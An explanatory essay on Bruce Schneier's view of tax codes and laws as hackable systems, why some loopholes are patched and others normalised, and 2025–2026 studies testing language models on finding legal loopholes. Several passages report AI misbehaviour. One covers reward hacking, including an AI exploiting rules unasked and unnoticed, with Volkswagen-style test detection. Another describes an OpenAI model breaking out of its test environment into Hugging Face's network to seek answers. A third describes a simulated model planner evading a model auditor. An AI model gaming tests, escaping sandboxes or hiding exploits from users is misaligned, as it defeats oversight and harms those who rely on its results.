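# Bruce Schneier on loopholes that are patched or normalized, and what changes when AI finds them

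## What Schneier means by a hack, and his 2021 forecast about AI

Bruce Schneier is a security technologist who teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)*, he helped create the Blowfish and Twofish encryption algorithms and has written more than a dozen books. Since 2021 he has argued that tax codes, financial regulations and election laws are systems of rules that people can hack much as they hack software, and that AI will become good at hacking them.

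In *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier (2021) defined a hack in two ways. The first definition is a "clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts the system's rules or norms "at the expense of some other part of that system." The second is something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Only the first requires that someone or something lose out, so a traveler who found an unforeseen use for her frequent-flier miles without harming anyone would meet only the second. Schneier's 2023 book, as quoted in *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)*, instead describes the loser as "someone else affected by the system." Taken together, the definitions describe a hack as a use of a system that its rules allow but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and that comes at someone else's expense.

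A hacker therefore follows the rules but defeats their purpose, whereas a cheat breaks them. One of Schneier's examples is the curved hockey stick. The first player to bend a blade got faster, more accurate shots and made the game more dangerous, but he broke no rule because nobody writing the rules had thought of it. Schneier says little about how hacks differ from innovations, which also take ingenuity, but his first definition implies a distinction. A hack works against a system's purpose and leaves somebody worse off, while an innovation can serve that purpose and benefit everybody.

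He also calls the definition subjective. Somebody has to decide what the designers intended, and two competent people can agree on every fact about a scheme but disagree on whether it is a hack. For example, hundreds of legislators vote for a tax act, some of them without reading it. A company's lawyers may then argue that a scheme follows the plain meaning of the statute, while a revenue official regards it as abuse.

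### The tax code as a program

Like a program, a tax code applies rules to an input and returns an output. The input is a taxpayer's financial information for the year, and the output is the tax owed. The rules are statutes, regulations, official rulings and court decisions. In principle, the same input always gives the same output.

Researchers at MIT and the MITRE Corporation looked at tax this way before Schneier did. They built STEALTH, a system that used AI to search for abusive tax schemes among business partnerships. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, the project was funded from 2012 through 2015. "We see the tax code as a calculator," Jacob Rosen, one of the researchers, said in MIT CSAIL's *Tax-evading corporations, watch out*.

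Programs have bugs, which are mistakes in their specification or programming. A large application has hundreds or thousands, and most never cause problems. Tax codes have bugs too. A drafter picks the wrong words, legislators overlook a case, or two provisions that make sense separately produce an absurd result together, which becomes more likely as the tax code grows. The US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000, though Schneier warns that credible estimates are hard to find.

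Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, which an attacker can deliberately trigger for gain. In tax, a vulnerability is called a loophole. An exploit is a scheme that uses the vulnerability, and tax professionals call it an avoidance strategy. Schneier compares tax attorneys and accountants to "black-hat" researchers, who look for software flaws to profit from.

His standard example of a loophole is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich." An American technology company assigned its intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, then used Irish and Dutch companies to shift profits to places with little or no tax. The flaw lay in how several countries' laws fitted together, not in any single statute. Schneier calls the whole arrangement a vulnerability, but by his own definitions the vulnerability is the mismatch between the laws, and the chain of subsidiaries is the exploit.

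### A bug that nobody could exploit

Schneier uses an error in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 to show that a bug need not be a loophole. The error left the families of dead service members with surprise tax bills. Nobody could exploit it, because it could only raise a tax bill. The example works well, but Schneier got two facts wrong. He wrote that a typo had classed military death benefits as earned income, and that Congress had still not fixed the mistake in April 2021.

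The cause was closer to the reverse, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Kiddie Tax and Military Survivors' Benefits* explains. The Defense Department pays an annuity to survivors. For some widows and widowers, the government reduced it dollar for dollar by the amount of another survivors' benefit, so many families put the annuity in a child's name. It then counted as the child's *unearned* income and fell under the "kiddie tax," a 1986 measure to stop wealthy parents from moving investments to children in lower tax brackets. Before the 2017 act, the child paid at the parent's rate if that was higher. The act substituted the rates for estates and trusts, which reach the top bracket at a much lower income. In 2019, the top rate of 37% started at $12,750 of taxable income for a trust and $510,300 for a single person, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation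 of Tax Legislation Enacted in the 116th Congress* (2022).

Roughly 9,900 children were drawing such annuities in September 2018. In the Washington Examiner's *How the GOP tax overhaul attempt to stop estate tax dodgers hit...*, one widow said her nine-year-old son's tax bill had gone up by about $5,000. According to congressional aides, the drafters had wanted to close a loophole through which rich families shifted income to their children, and nobody had noticed that the patch created a bug affecting military families.

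Congress corrected it on December 20, 2019, about sixteen months before Schneier's essay appeared. Section 501 of the SECURE Act, a retirement law inside a larger spending package, restored the parent's rate from 2020 onward. It also let families choose that rate retroactively for 2018 and 2019, and the IRS told them how to file amended returns. Earlier in 2019 the Senate had passed the *Gold Star Family Tax Relief Act*, which would have treated the benefits "as earned income." That bill would have been unnecessary if a typo had already had that effect. Schneier's footnote cites a November 14, 2019 news story about the pressure on lawmakers to act, so he was probably relying on a report that went out of date five weeks later. He repeats both claims in a shorter essay, *Hacking the Tax Code*.

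He was using the case to show that legislatures patch slowly, and a weaker version of that point still holds. Congress took two years to fix a mistake that, in Schneier's words, "everyone acknowledged." Tax authorities can sometimes move faster. The 2017 act also capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, and some taxpayers thought of paying their 2018 property tax in 2017 to avoid the cap. Before the year ended, the Internal Revenue Service ruled that this would not work in most cases.

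Schneier separates such accidents from provisions that lobbyists plant, such as the 2017 act's special break for oil and gas investment partnerships. He likens planted provisions to backdoors, weaknesses that a programmer builds into software for later use. The hack takes place in the legislative process, when the clause is put into the law. A company that later uses the clause is not hacking the tax code, because somebody intended it to work that way. Planted provisions are harder to remove than drafting errors because, unlike the errors, they have someone to defend them from the start. Neither a person nor a machine can reliably tell the two apart by searching the statute, since the wording of a clause does not show whether its sponsor knew what it would do.

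### Two ways an AI could find a loophole

AI researchers had their own version of the problem, called reward hacking, before Schneier took it up. In reward hacking, an AI system reaches its stated goal in a way its designers did not want. In 2018 a programmer tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture by rewarding it for not hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backward, because it had no bumper sensors on its back and could hit furniture without losing the reward. The story is an anecdote from a Twitter post, not an experiment, but it shows how a system can satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

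Schneier concludes from this that AI could find loopholes in law in two ways. Someone could ask for them, as when a bank or a corporation gives an AI the world's tax codes and tells it to look for profitable schemes. Or an AI pursuing some other goal could find a loophole without being asked, as the vacuum cleaner did. Schneier considers the second more dangerous because people might never learn that it had happened. Modern AI systems often cannot give a usable explanation of how they reached a result, and a user who likes the result has little reason to investigate.

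Schneier illustrates the danger with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognize an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The scheme went undetected for over ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University tested the cars in ordinary driving. Schneier calls it a hack, although by his own distinction it was cheating, because it was illegal. He asks what would happen if engineers asked an AI for software that maximized performance and passed the test. The AI might find the same trick, and the engineers would see only the excellent results.

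Schneier's 2021 forecast was a thought experiment. He conceded that his main examples of reward hacking came from simulations. His closest example from society at large was recommendation engines, which push people toward extreme content because it holds their attention. He had a better example by August 2026, when he gave the talk that became *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). During a test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to look for the answers, though nobody had asked it to. But this happened on computer networks, where AI was already strong, and people discovered it. That an AI might quietly exploit a tax or banking rule while doing something else remains conjecture.

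### The forecast

Schneier expected AI to change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. A search that takes experts months or years might take an AI days, or even seconds. By scale he meant how widely people could use a hack once an AI had found it. He cited a small precedent in DoNotPay, an automated service that had helped drivers overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. By scope he meant how many decisions people hand over to AI, such as who gets a loan or bail, since a hack can do more damage when the system makes more of them. In the 2026 talk he added sophistication, arguing that an AI can keep track of more variables than a person can and so construct more intricate schemes.

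In 2021, Schneier thought AI would find hacks in finance first, because financial rules already suit computation. Someone could give an AI the world's financial data, laws and news, and set it the goal of "maximum profit legally." He guessed that this was not very far off.

Schneier asked how many unknown tax loopholes an AI would find: "Dozens? Hundreds? Thousands?" He wrote that he had no idea, but that people would probably find out "within the next decade," or by about 2031. The numbers should not be read as an estimate, since they vary across his writing. *Hacking the Tax Code* has "Dozens or millions?", and his summary of *A Hacker's Mind* has ten, a hundred or maybe a thousand. When Harvard Magazine published *Prepare for AI Hackers* in 2023, he was also reluctant to say when the first fully autonomous AI hackers would begin operating, suggesting only that it would be sooner than anyone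 thinks.

Schneier's forecast is firmer about institutions. Legislatures, courts and tax authorities developed their ways of handling hacks when only humans looked for them, and Schneier argued that no existing system of government could cope with hundreds of new tax loopholes at once. His claim doesn't depend on the exact number, but it assumes that the loopholes are real and usable and that governments have no quicker remedy than amending each rule in turn.

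### Ambiguity as a defense

In the 2021 essay, Schneier also gave a reason to expect delay. Before an AI could search a system for hacks, somebody had to formalize all the rules in terms a computer could process, define a goal, and give the AI feedback on how well it was doing. This is easy for the board game Go, since the rules are exact and every game ends in a win or a loss. A tax code is harder because, although much of it consists of formulas, some provisions are ambiguous and difficult to translate into computer code. He predicted "full employment for tax lawyers for the foreseeable future." Sport and politics looked harder still. To invent the curved hockey stick, an AI would have to understand the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck as well as the rulebook. Schneier therefore expected ambiguity to protect most human systems in the near term. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*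 reports a 2022 conference talk in which he made the same argument.

This seems to conflict with another passage of the same essay, where Schneier says that systems based on flexible norms are *more* vulnerable than those with rigid rules, because they are more open to interpretation and so have more loopholes. Both statements can be true, because vague rules give a human hacker more to work with but keep out a machine that needs exact ones. This protection ends once an AI can interpret a vague rule about as well as a lawyer can, because it can then use the same loopholes.

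Language models now work directly on rules in ordinary prose, but *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) presented a prototype that still needed formalized rules, and proposed to extend it by formalizing more. Schneier has largely dropped the ambiguity argument. In 2021 he used a request for a cup of coffee to show how much context people take for granted and an AI lacks, but in the 2026 talk he granted that a current language model would almost certainly handle that request correctly.

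Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. In May 2026, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the same abilities "almost certainly apply" to tax codes and other complex regulations. He was inferring this from software, and experiments on legal texts have only begun to test it. He expected that lawyers would still have to sort the results, since an AI will also propose many tricks that fail. He was "confident" that the major investment banks were already running such searches in secret, though he named no bank and cited no evidence, and by the August talk he only suspected it.

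## A Hacker's Mind: why some hacks are closed and others become accepted

In his 2023 book *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier examines how the people who run a system respond when someone finds a loophole in it. He does this mainly in two short chapters, "The Hacking Life Cycle" and "Societal Hacks Are Often Normalized." In *Book Bite*, a summary of the book, he says that someone usually discovers a hack and uses it, and others copy it until the people in charge notice. Those people then either change the rules to stop it or make room for it, so that it becomes "the new normal." Schneier calls this second response normalization. People tolerate the hack, then treat it as ordinary practice, and sometimes write it into law.

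Software companies normally patch the vulnerabilities that hacks exploit. Elsewhere the process is slower and less formal, and a hack can be either closed or accepted. Basketball leagues tried to ban dunking, then accepted it because fans liked it. The filibuster, which Schneier traces to the Roman senator Cato the Younger in 60 BCE, is now part of how the US Senate works.

Schneier's favorite example of a patch is the six-wheeled Formula One car that the Tyrrell team unveiled in 1975, when the rulebook did not mention the number of wheels. In the Ash Center interview *Hacking to harm and heal democracy*, he says the sport quickly closed the loophole. But his *Everything Is Hackable* dates the ban to 1983, which means the sport took eight years to close it, even with a single rule-making body. Tyrrell had stopped racing the car after the 1977 season.

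### Who decides, and why money helps

When a single body runs a system, as in Formula One or an airline's frequent-flier program, that body judges the hack. Tax has no single judge. A legislature can amend the statute, a tax authority can issue a ruling, and a court can reject the taxpayer's reading. Schneier concedes in his 2021 essay that it can be hard to tell whose job it is. When nobody is in charge, he looks to the courts, where one side proposes a new reading of the law, the other side objects, and a judge decides between them.

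"The rich are better at hacking," Schneier writes in the book. They can pay experts to search for loopholes, put more money through the ones they find, and influence the people who judge them. In Marketplace's *Inside the "hacker" culture of the rich and powerful* (2023), he adds that they hire attorneys to keep their hacks legal and unpatched. The novelist Cory Doctorow, reviewing the book in Pluralistic's *Bruce Schneier's "A Hacker's Mind"*, lists some ways to do this with tax loopholes. A company can win a court case over an exotic reading of the tax code, lobby Congress to legalize that reading retroactively before a judge rejects it, or persuade Congress to cut the budget for tax inspectors.

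Uber and other ride-hailing companies, for example, described themselves as internet platforms that only connect drivers with passengers. By that reasoning, labor and safety rules could not bind them because they had no drivers on staff and owned no cars, according to Harvard Kennedy School's interview with Schneier. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many of the drivers employees. The companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, voters approved it in 2020, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. The companies did not simply buy the result, since voters decided it, but the drivers could hardly have paid for a campaign on that scale.

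In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier (2023) extends the argument to AI. He expects the system that finds new tax loopholes to be "in the basement of a multinational financial corporation," working for the corporation's clients.

### Four hacks and what became of them

Homeowners who prepaid their 2018 property tax were trying to get around the 2017 tax act's new $10,000 annual limit on the federal deduction for state and local taxes. Congress had foreseen this trick for state income tax and blocked it in the act, but had left out property tax. New York's governor signed an order to help residents pay early. The act became law on December 22, and on December 27 the IRS announced that a prepayment counted only if the local authority had already assessed the tax. Some homeowners met that condition, but those who had estimated a future bill and sent a check did not. The IRS could act in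 five days because it was interpreting the law and did not need Congress to amend it.

The Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich lasted much longer. Ireland generally based a company's tax residence on where it was managed, and the United States on where it was incorporated. An American technology company could therefore incorporate a subsidiary in Ireland, give it the foreign rights to its software, and run it from Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax. The Irish authorities regarded the subsidiary as Bermudan, and the American authorities as Irish. A second Irish subsidiary made the sales and sent most of the profit to Bermuda as royalties, through a Dutch company to avoid Irish withholding tax.

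Google moved almost €20 billion to Bermuda through its Dutch company in 2017 alone. Schneier cites an estimate that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes that year. This one exploit cannot account for that whole amount, since the federal corporate income tax raised about $297 billion in total.

Ireland, the Netherlands or the United States could each have closed the loophole. Ireland did so after years of pressure from the European Union, the OECD and the US Senate. In October 2014 its finance minister announced that companies incorporated in Ireland would count as Irish tax residents, starting in 2015 for new companies and at the end of 2020 for existing ones. The same budget promised a lower tax rate on income from patents and software. Some companies later moved their intellectual property to Ireland itself, where they could deduct its cost from their taxable profits.

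The carried interest loophole is still open. Private equity and hedge fund managers take part of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, commonly 20%. Under partnership tax rules, partners report profit as the same type of income the fund earned. If the fund made a long-term capital gain, the manager reports a capital gain too, even though the manager earned it by working and other people put up most of the money. The top federal rate is 20% on such gains and 37% on salary, not counting a 3.8% surtax that can apply to investment income.

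Congress could change how carried interest is taxed, and some tax lawyers think the Treasury could do it alone. The House voted several times between 2007 and 2010 to tax it as ordinary income, but the Senate never agreed. The 2017 tax act raised the holding period for the lower rate from one year to three, which had little effect on private equity funds because they usually hold companies longer than that. In 2022 Senate Democrats proposed five years, then dropped the idea to win Senator Kyrsten Sinema's vote. In February 2025 President Trump asked Congress to end the break, but the tax act he signed that July left the three-year rule in place.

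That rule is a weak patch that also helped normalize the practice. Congress has now set by statute how long a fund manager must wait for the lower rate, so the result is hard to call unforeseen. Defenders of carried interest say it was never a loophole, because partners who contribute work have always shared in a partnership's gains.

Schneier also counts NOW accounts as a banking hack. The Banking Act of 1933 stopped banks from paying interest on checking accounts. In 1970 a savings bank in Worcester, Massachusetts, asked the state for permission to let customers draw on an interest-bearing savings account with a "negotiable order of withdrawal," which worked like a check. The state's banking commissioner refused. The bank sued, and in 1972 the state's highest court found that nothing in Massachusetts law prohibited the idea.

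Commercial banks, which had been paying no interest on checking deposits, wanted the accounts stopped. In 1973 Congress confined the accounts to Massachusetts and New Hampshire, but over the next few years it let them spread through New England, New York and New Jersey. A 1980 law allowed them nationwide. In 2010 Congress repealed the ban on interest altogether, almost forty years after one savings bank found a way around it.

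### Does the outcome depend on who benefits?

Schneier usually says only that the hacks of the wealthy are "more likely to become normalized." The New York Times' *How to Know if You're a Hacker, and Other Life Hacks* (2023) reports a stronger version, in which only the rich have the resources to exploit the system's weaknesses and society seldom penalizes them for it. The NOW accounts are a counterexample to the stronger version, because a small savings bank and its depositors won against much larger banks.

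The claim about odds is harder to test, because a single case cannot refute it. If it is right, then when two hacks get around the same rule at a similar cost, the one with richer and better-connected users should survive more often. The $10,000 cap on state and local tax deductions led to such a pair. Several states offered residents a tax credit for donating to state-run charitable funds, so that a homeowner could swap a capped tax deduction for a charitable one outside the cap. The Treasury blocked this by regulation in 2019. Because the cap applied to individuals and not to businesses, many states also began taxing partnerships and similar firms directly and giving the owners a matching credit. The IRS approved that scheme in 2020. In 2025 the House voted to restrict it for law firms, medical practices and some other professions, but the final act left it unchanged.

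So business owners kept their exploit while ordinary homeowners lost theirs, much as Schneier would predict, but the comparison is imperfect. The business owners also had the better legal argument, because Congress had written in a footnote to its report on the 2017 act that taxes on a business itself would still reduce its owners' taxable income. And the homeowners were hardly poor, since the cap affected only people with large state and local tax bills.

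The end of the Double Irish counts against any claim that wealth guarantees normalization, because some of the richest companies in the world lost a scheme worth billions to them. It counts less against the claim that wealth makes normalization more likely, since the companies had six years' notice and a new Irish tax break to move to. Their opponents, the governments losing the revenue, were also powerful. But if the theory can always explain a hack's fate afterward by saying the stronger side won, it fits any outcome. To make a prediction, Schneier would have to say beforehand which side is stronger.

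Gridlock explains many of the same facts without reference to wealth. A new federal statute needs the House, the Senate and usually the president, and most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100, so any hack that only Congress can close will probably last. This fits carried interest and the prepaid property tax, which the IRS could handle without Congress. It also fits the tax error that affected military survivors' benefits. Nobody defended that error, but correcting it still took two years.

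But gridlock does not fully explain why the carried interest loophole survived in 2022. Senate Democrats were using a procedure that needed only a simple majority, and the bill already included the change, but they passed it without the change after Sinema objected. The Associated Press reported that she had received nearly $1 million over the previous year from people in private equity, hedge funds and venture capital. The donations suggest how money and gridlock work together, though they don't prove why she objected, since donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Someone who wants to keep a loophole only has to block changes to it, and in an evenly divided Senate one member may be enough.

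In a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the government adopted about 45% of changes when four in five affluent Americans favored them, and 18% when only one in five did. The preferences of the affluent therefore seemed to matter a great deal, but most changes failed even with their support. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people agree on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence. The study also covered policies in general rather than loopholes. Nobody seems to have taken a large sample of loopholes and recorded who gained from each and whether it survived.

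Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the book relies too heavily on this one explanation. In *Hacking and the Social Contract* (2023), he recommends it highly but complains that Schneier examines a complicated case, such as the banks' evasion of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, "only to reduce the problem to simple questions of power and wealth." His main evidence is a book by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argues that lobbying works through information as well as money. This is a fair point about carried interest, since a legislator may need an expert to explain the rule before voting on it. But it only partly answers Schneier, because the experts with time to explain the rule mostly work for the industry.

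### Hacks worth keeping

Schneier does not want every hack closed. In *Everything Is Hackable*, he calls hacking a way for systems to evolve faster than they do through legislation. His example in the Ash Center interview is the English law of trespass, which had traditionally applied to private individuals who entered each other's land. In 1763, he says, it came to cover government agents too. He is probably thinking of the lawsuits that the politician John Wilkes and his printers brought against officials who had searched their premises. Nobody had designed the law for that purpose, and the officials lost by the change, but few people today would want to undo it.

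Harm to somebody cannot be the test for closing a hack, because hacks worth keeping can also have losers. The obvious alternative is whether society as a whole gains, and Schneier says that society, not the hacker, should judge that. He doesn't say how to measure the gain, or how to weigh a small benefit to many people against a large loss to a few. *Book Bite* ends with the question of whether anyone can develop a framework for deciding when to prevent hacking and when to encourage it.

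In his interview with Harvard Magazine, Schneier said a good judge of hacks would make decisions that are fast, inclusive, transparent and agile. These qualities can conflict. The IRS ruling of December 2017 was fast, but the public had no say in it. NOW accounts became legal everywhere only after a decade of argument in court and in Congress. The New York Times found Schneier's remedies "too vague to be of real comfort," and on this point the criticism is justified.

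### The objection that law is not code

A computer runs whatever its program allows, including steps the programmer would have objected to, but a court or tax authority can use what lawyers call anti-abuse doctrines to disregard a scheme that meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. If courts can do this, many of the loopholes Schneier describes may not be loopholes.

The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a new corporation, had her company transfer the shares to it under the rules for tax-free reorganizations, dissolved it six days after creating it, and received the shares. She sold them and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less. She had followed the statute step by step,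 and the Board of Tax Appeals, reading it literally, sided with her. The Supreme Court ruled against her unanimously in 1935. Justice Sutherland wrote that the question was whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended." The Court held that a transfer to a short-lived corporation that did no business was not a reorganization in that sense.

Later courts developed the economic substance doctrine from *Gregory*, and Congress put it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who fails either test loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not disclose the relevant facts.

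When a court rejects a tax scheme, the government can collect the tax on transactions from years before, with interest, whereas a software patch stops the next attack but does not return what the last attacker took. The risk of losing in court later also makes a newly found loophole worth less to its finder.

Schneier only partly explains why some hacks are closed and others become accepted. In *New Book*, his blog post announcing the book, a reader objected that a loophole which survives an audit or a trial is a legitimate part of the rules. Schneier replied "Yes. Exactly," and added that hackers, too, understand the code better than its developers do. He therefore treats the judge as part of the system that the hacker has to beat. But that makes it hard to say, before a court has ruled, whether a clever scheme is a hack or just a mistake about the law. According to the Cyberlaw Podcast's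 *"Hacker's Mind" Meets Lawyer's Mind* (2023), Schneier admits that the analogy has limits, partly because it is often hard to separate bending a rule from breaking it. In her Financial Times review, Becky Hogge also thought he knew that code and law follow different logics, though she found the metaphor "stretched thin" in places.

The objection would be stronger if anti-abuse doctrines worked more often. They fail when Congress has deliberately written an artificial rule, because a court then has no deeper purpose to enforce. In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner*, a 2017 appeals case, two brothers had put $3,500 each into Roth retirement accounts, whose investments grow tax-free. The accounts then held an interest in an export company that existed only to save tax. Through it, the family business moved over $5 million into the accounts, far more than the legal limit on contributions. The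 IRS argued the payments were disguised contributions. The court sided with the family because Congress had designed such export companies to have no substance and had let retirement accounts own them.

Schneier's book describes how the investor Peter Thiel used less than $2,000 in a Roth account to buy 1.7 million PayPal shares at a tenth of a cent each. His tax-free holding grew to $5 billion. Kirkus Reviews quotes this example in Schneier on Security's *News in the Category "Book Reviews"*.

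Courts can also do little when a scheme has real economic effects. A fund manager's share of the profits is a real bargain with investors who want the manager to have something at stake, so a judge cannot disregard it as a sham. The Double Irish used real subsidiaries that held rights and earned income, and an American judge could not have changed Ireland's definition of residence.

Even where a doctrine works, the tax authority has to notice the scheme, audit the taxpayer and win in court. The Supreme Court ruled on Evelyn Gregory's six-day corporation more than six years after she dissolved it.

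## Tests of whether AI can find loopholes in real law, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers began testing whether language models could find loopholes in law, as Schneier had forecast. The first scores were low, but the models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. In October 2026 two researchers used language models to find what look like real, previously unrecorded flaws in German regulations.

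### Two simulations of known schemes

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, a March 2025 paper by Peter Fratrič and two colleagues, describes a prototype that looked for the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich. The researchers turned a selection of company and tax rules into code. Their program started with an American company that owned a patent, and could create subsidiaries and license or transfer the patent. For each resulting group of companies, it calculated the tax due and the profit left over.

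The researchers then compared groups that did the same business in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The groups' profits fell into distinct bands, whereas a law neutral between corporate structures would have left them all with about the same profit. Structures in the top band used each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other bands. A second program searched for features the profitable structures shared. It produced a diagram of an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it onward.

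The system found the core of the Double Irish, though nobody had programmed the scheme into it. But the researchers had the scheme in mind when they chose which laws to encode, so the search was far easier than one through a whole tax code. Language models were used only to translate a user's sentences into code, and even the larger ones were too unreliable at it.

Two months later, Bhattacharya (2025), an MIT master's student, gave language models a bigger role. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* describes two models competing in a simulated tax network. One acted as a tax planner and proposed transactions that would lower the tax bill without arousing suspicion. The other acted as an auditor and wrote patterns for detecting avoidance. Both adapted over many rounds. The planner repeatedly arrived at a known partnership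 scheme, iBOB (Installment Bogus Optional Basis), and also found variants that worked better than the known ones. The auditor responded with more targeted patterns, and the advantage shifted back and forth.

Bhattacharya's advisers, Una-May O'Reilly and Erik Hemberg, had worked on STEALTH, an earlier MIT system for finding abusive partnership schemes. The new variants are more than a rediscovery, but they belong to a family of schemes that the project set out to study. They also succeeded against a simulated auditor, which, unlike a real one, could not ask for documents or go to court.

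### Flaws planted in statutes

Greg Sadler and Nathan Sherburn, of the Australian organization Good Ancestors, were less interested in tax than in whether an AI could disrupt a government. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer does not know about and so has had no time to fix. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, applied the term to law and set five criteria:

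- It is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
- It takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
- It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count.
- It seriously disrupts government or some other part of society.
- It takes weeks or months to fix.

Unlike a tax loophole, a Legal Zero-Day need not make money for anyone. The model case is the Australian dual citizenship crisis of 2017. Section 44(i) of the constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but people can inherit another country's citizenship without knowing it. When members of Parliament began checking, several found they were ineligible to sit. This put the government's majority at risk and led to about 18 months of by-elections and uncertainty.

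The case fits the criteria less neatly than Sadler and Sherburn suggest. They write that the discovery forced the Deputy Prime Minister to resign and that no court ruling caused the crisis. Two senators resigned in July 2017 as soon as they learned of their second citizenships, but the Deputy Prime Minister, Barnaby Joyce, stayed in office until October, when the High Court ruled that he had been ineligible for election. The court had already applied the same rule in 1999 to unseat a senator-elect who was also a British citizen. In 2017, people mostly discovered facts about their own parents and birthplaces. An AI reading statutes could have warned that such cases were likely, but it would have needed family records to find them.

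To test models, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant flaws in existing legislation. Each lawyer chose a law they knew well, found a clause that much of it depended on, and reworded the clause in a way that looked reasonable but broke something important. In one puzzle, the lawyer slightly altered some technical definitions. The new definitions still matched the ordinary meaning of the words, but tracing them through the act showed that it no longer covered conduct it was meant to prohibit. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The model received the original and altered texts, with instructions to act as a reviewer for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel and report any serious failures, gaps or loopholes.

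The study appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026. In *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, Diakopoulos (2026) reports that the journal version used nine puzzles from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. No model found more than 10% of the planted flaws. Every model failed on four of the puzzles, and detection rates for the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. The journal version tested a large and a small model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These appear to be the same six models as in the preprint, so the later publication date does not mean the results are newer.

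In the preprint, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 10%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 6.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.2%, less than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These rankings mean little because the margins of error are large. Gemini's is 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be close to zero or above 20%. Gemini tried each puzzle ten times, and if those 90 attempts had been independent, the margin would have been about 6 points. The actual margin is probably wider because results depended heavily on the puzzle, with a model solving one fairly often and another never.

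The test was in some ways easier than searching real law, because lawyers had cut the legislation down to the relevant parts and a model could find the changes by comparing the old wording with the new. The scoring was harsher than real law would be, because each puzzle had one accepted answer and a model got no credit for finding a different genuine flaw. Sadler and Sherburn used o3 to mark the answers, and it agreed with human lawyers on all 25 responses they checked. They write that the models did much worse than legal experts would, but they report no scores for lawyers on the same puzzles. Those scores would be useful, since the puzzles were designed to get past lawyers with some knowledge of the relevant law.

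Diakopoulos expects models to do much better with web search and other tools, which the test did not allow. That seems likely, though search would also make it harder to tell whether a model had found a flaw by reasoning or looked it up.

### Known tax schemes and one new one

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models could build a tax scheme that works, as a tax planner must, whereas Sadler and Sherburn's models had to find a mistake. The researchers assembled 36 known American tax schemes, 29 of them from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of transactions it considers abusive. The public descriptions leave out the details, so a tax lawyer spent at least nine hours reconstructing each scheme. Each scheme's file contained extracts from the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and goals, the steps of the scheme, an analysis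 of why it arguably worked, and a sabotaged step that would make it fail.

In the first task, each model had to verify a scheme by judging whether it was "viable" and whether it was "correct," because tax law has more than one standard. A scheme is viable if a taxpayer could reasonably argue for it, which may be enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it. It is correct only if it would hold up in court. Without the lawyer's analysis, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 each called 35 of the 36 schemes viable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 34 viable.

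The models' handling of the sabotaged schemes makes those scores less impressive. A competent tax lawyer would have rejected all 36, but Claude called 20 of them viable, Gemini called 14 viable, and o3 called 12 viable. Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model included for comparison, called 31 viable. The models often invented facts that would let a broken scheme succeed.

On the stricter question, o3, Claude and Gemini rejected every sabotaged scheme, but this is weak evidence of their skill because Blair-Stanek and colleagues had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until those three models rejected them all. The researchers had also revised the lawyer's analyses to answer the models' objections, and a model checking a new scheme would have neither form of help.

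In the second task, the researchers removed one step from a scheme and asked the model to supply it. They did this for 144 steps, and o3 graded the answers from 0 to 3. The best result was full marks on slightly more than half. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the scores of the three stronger models, but adding a second lowered them.

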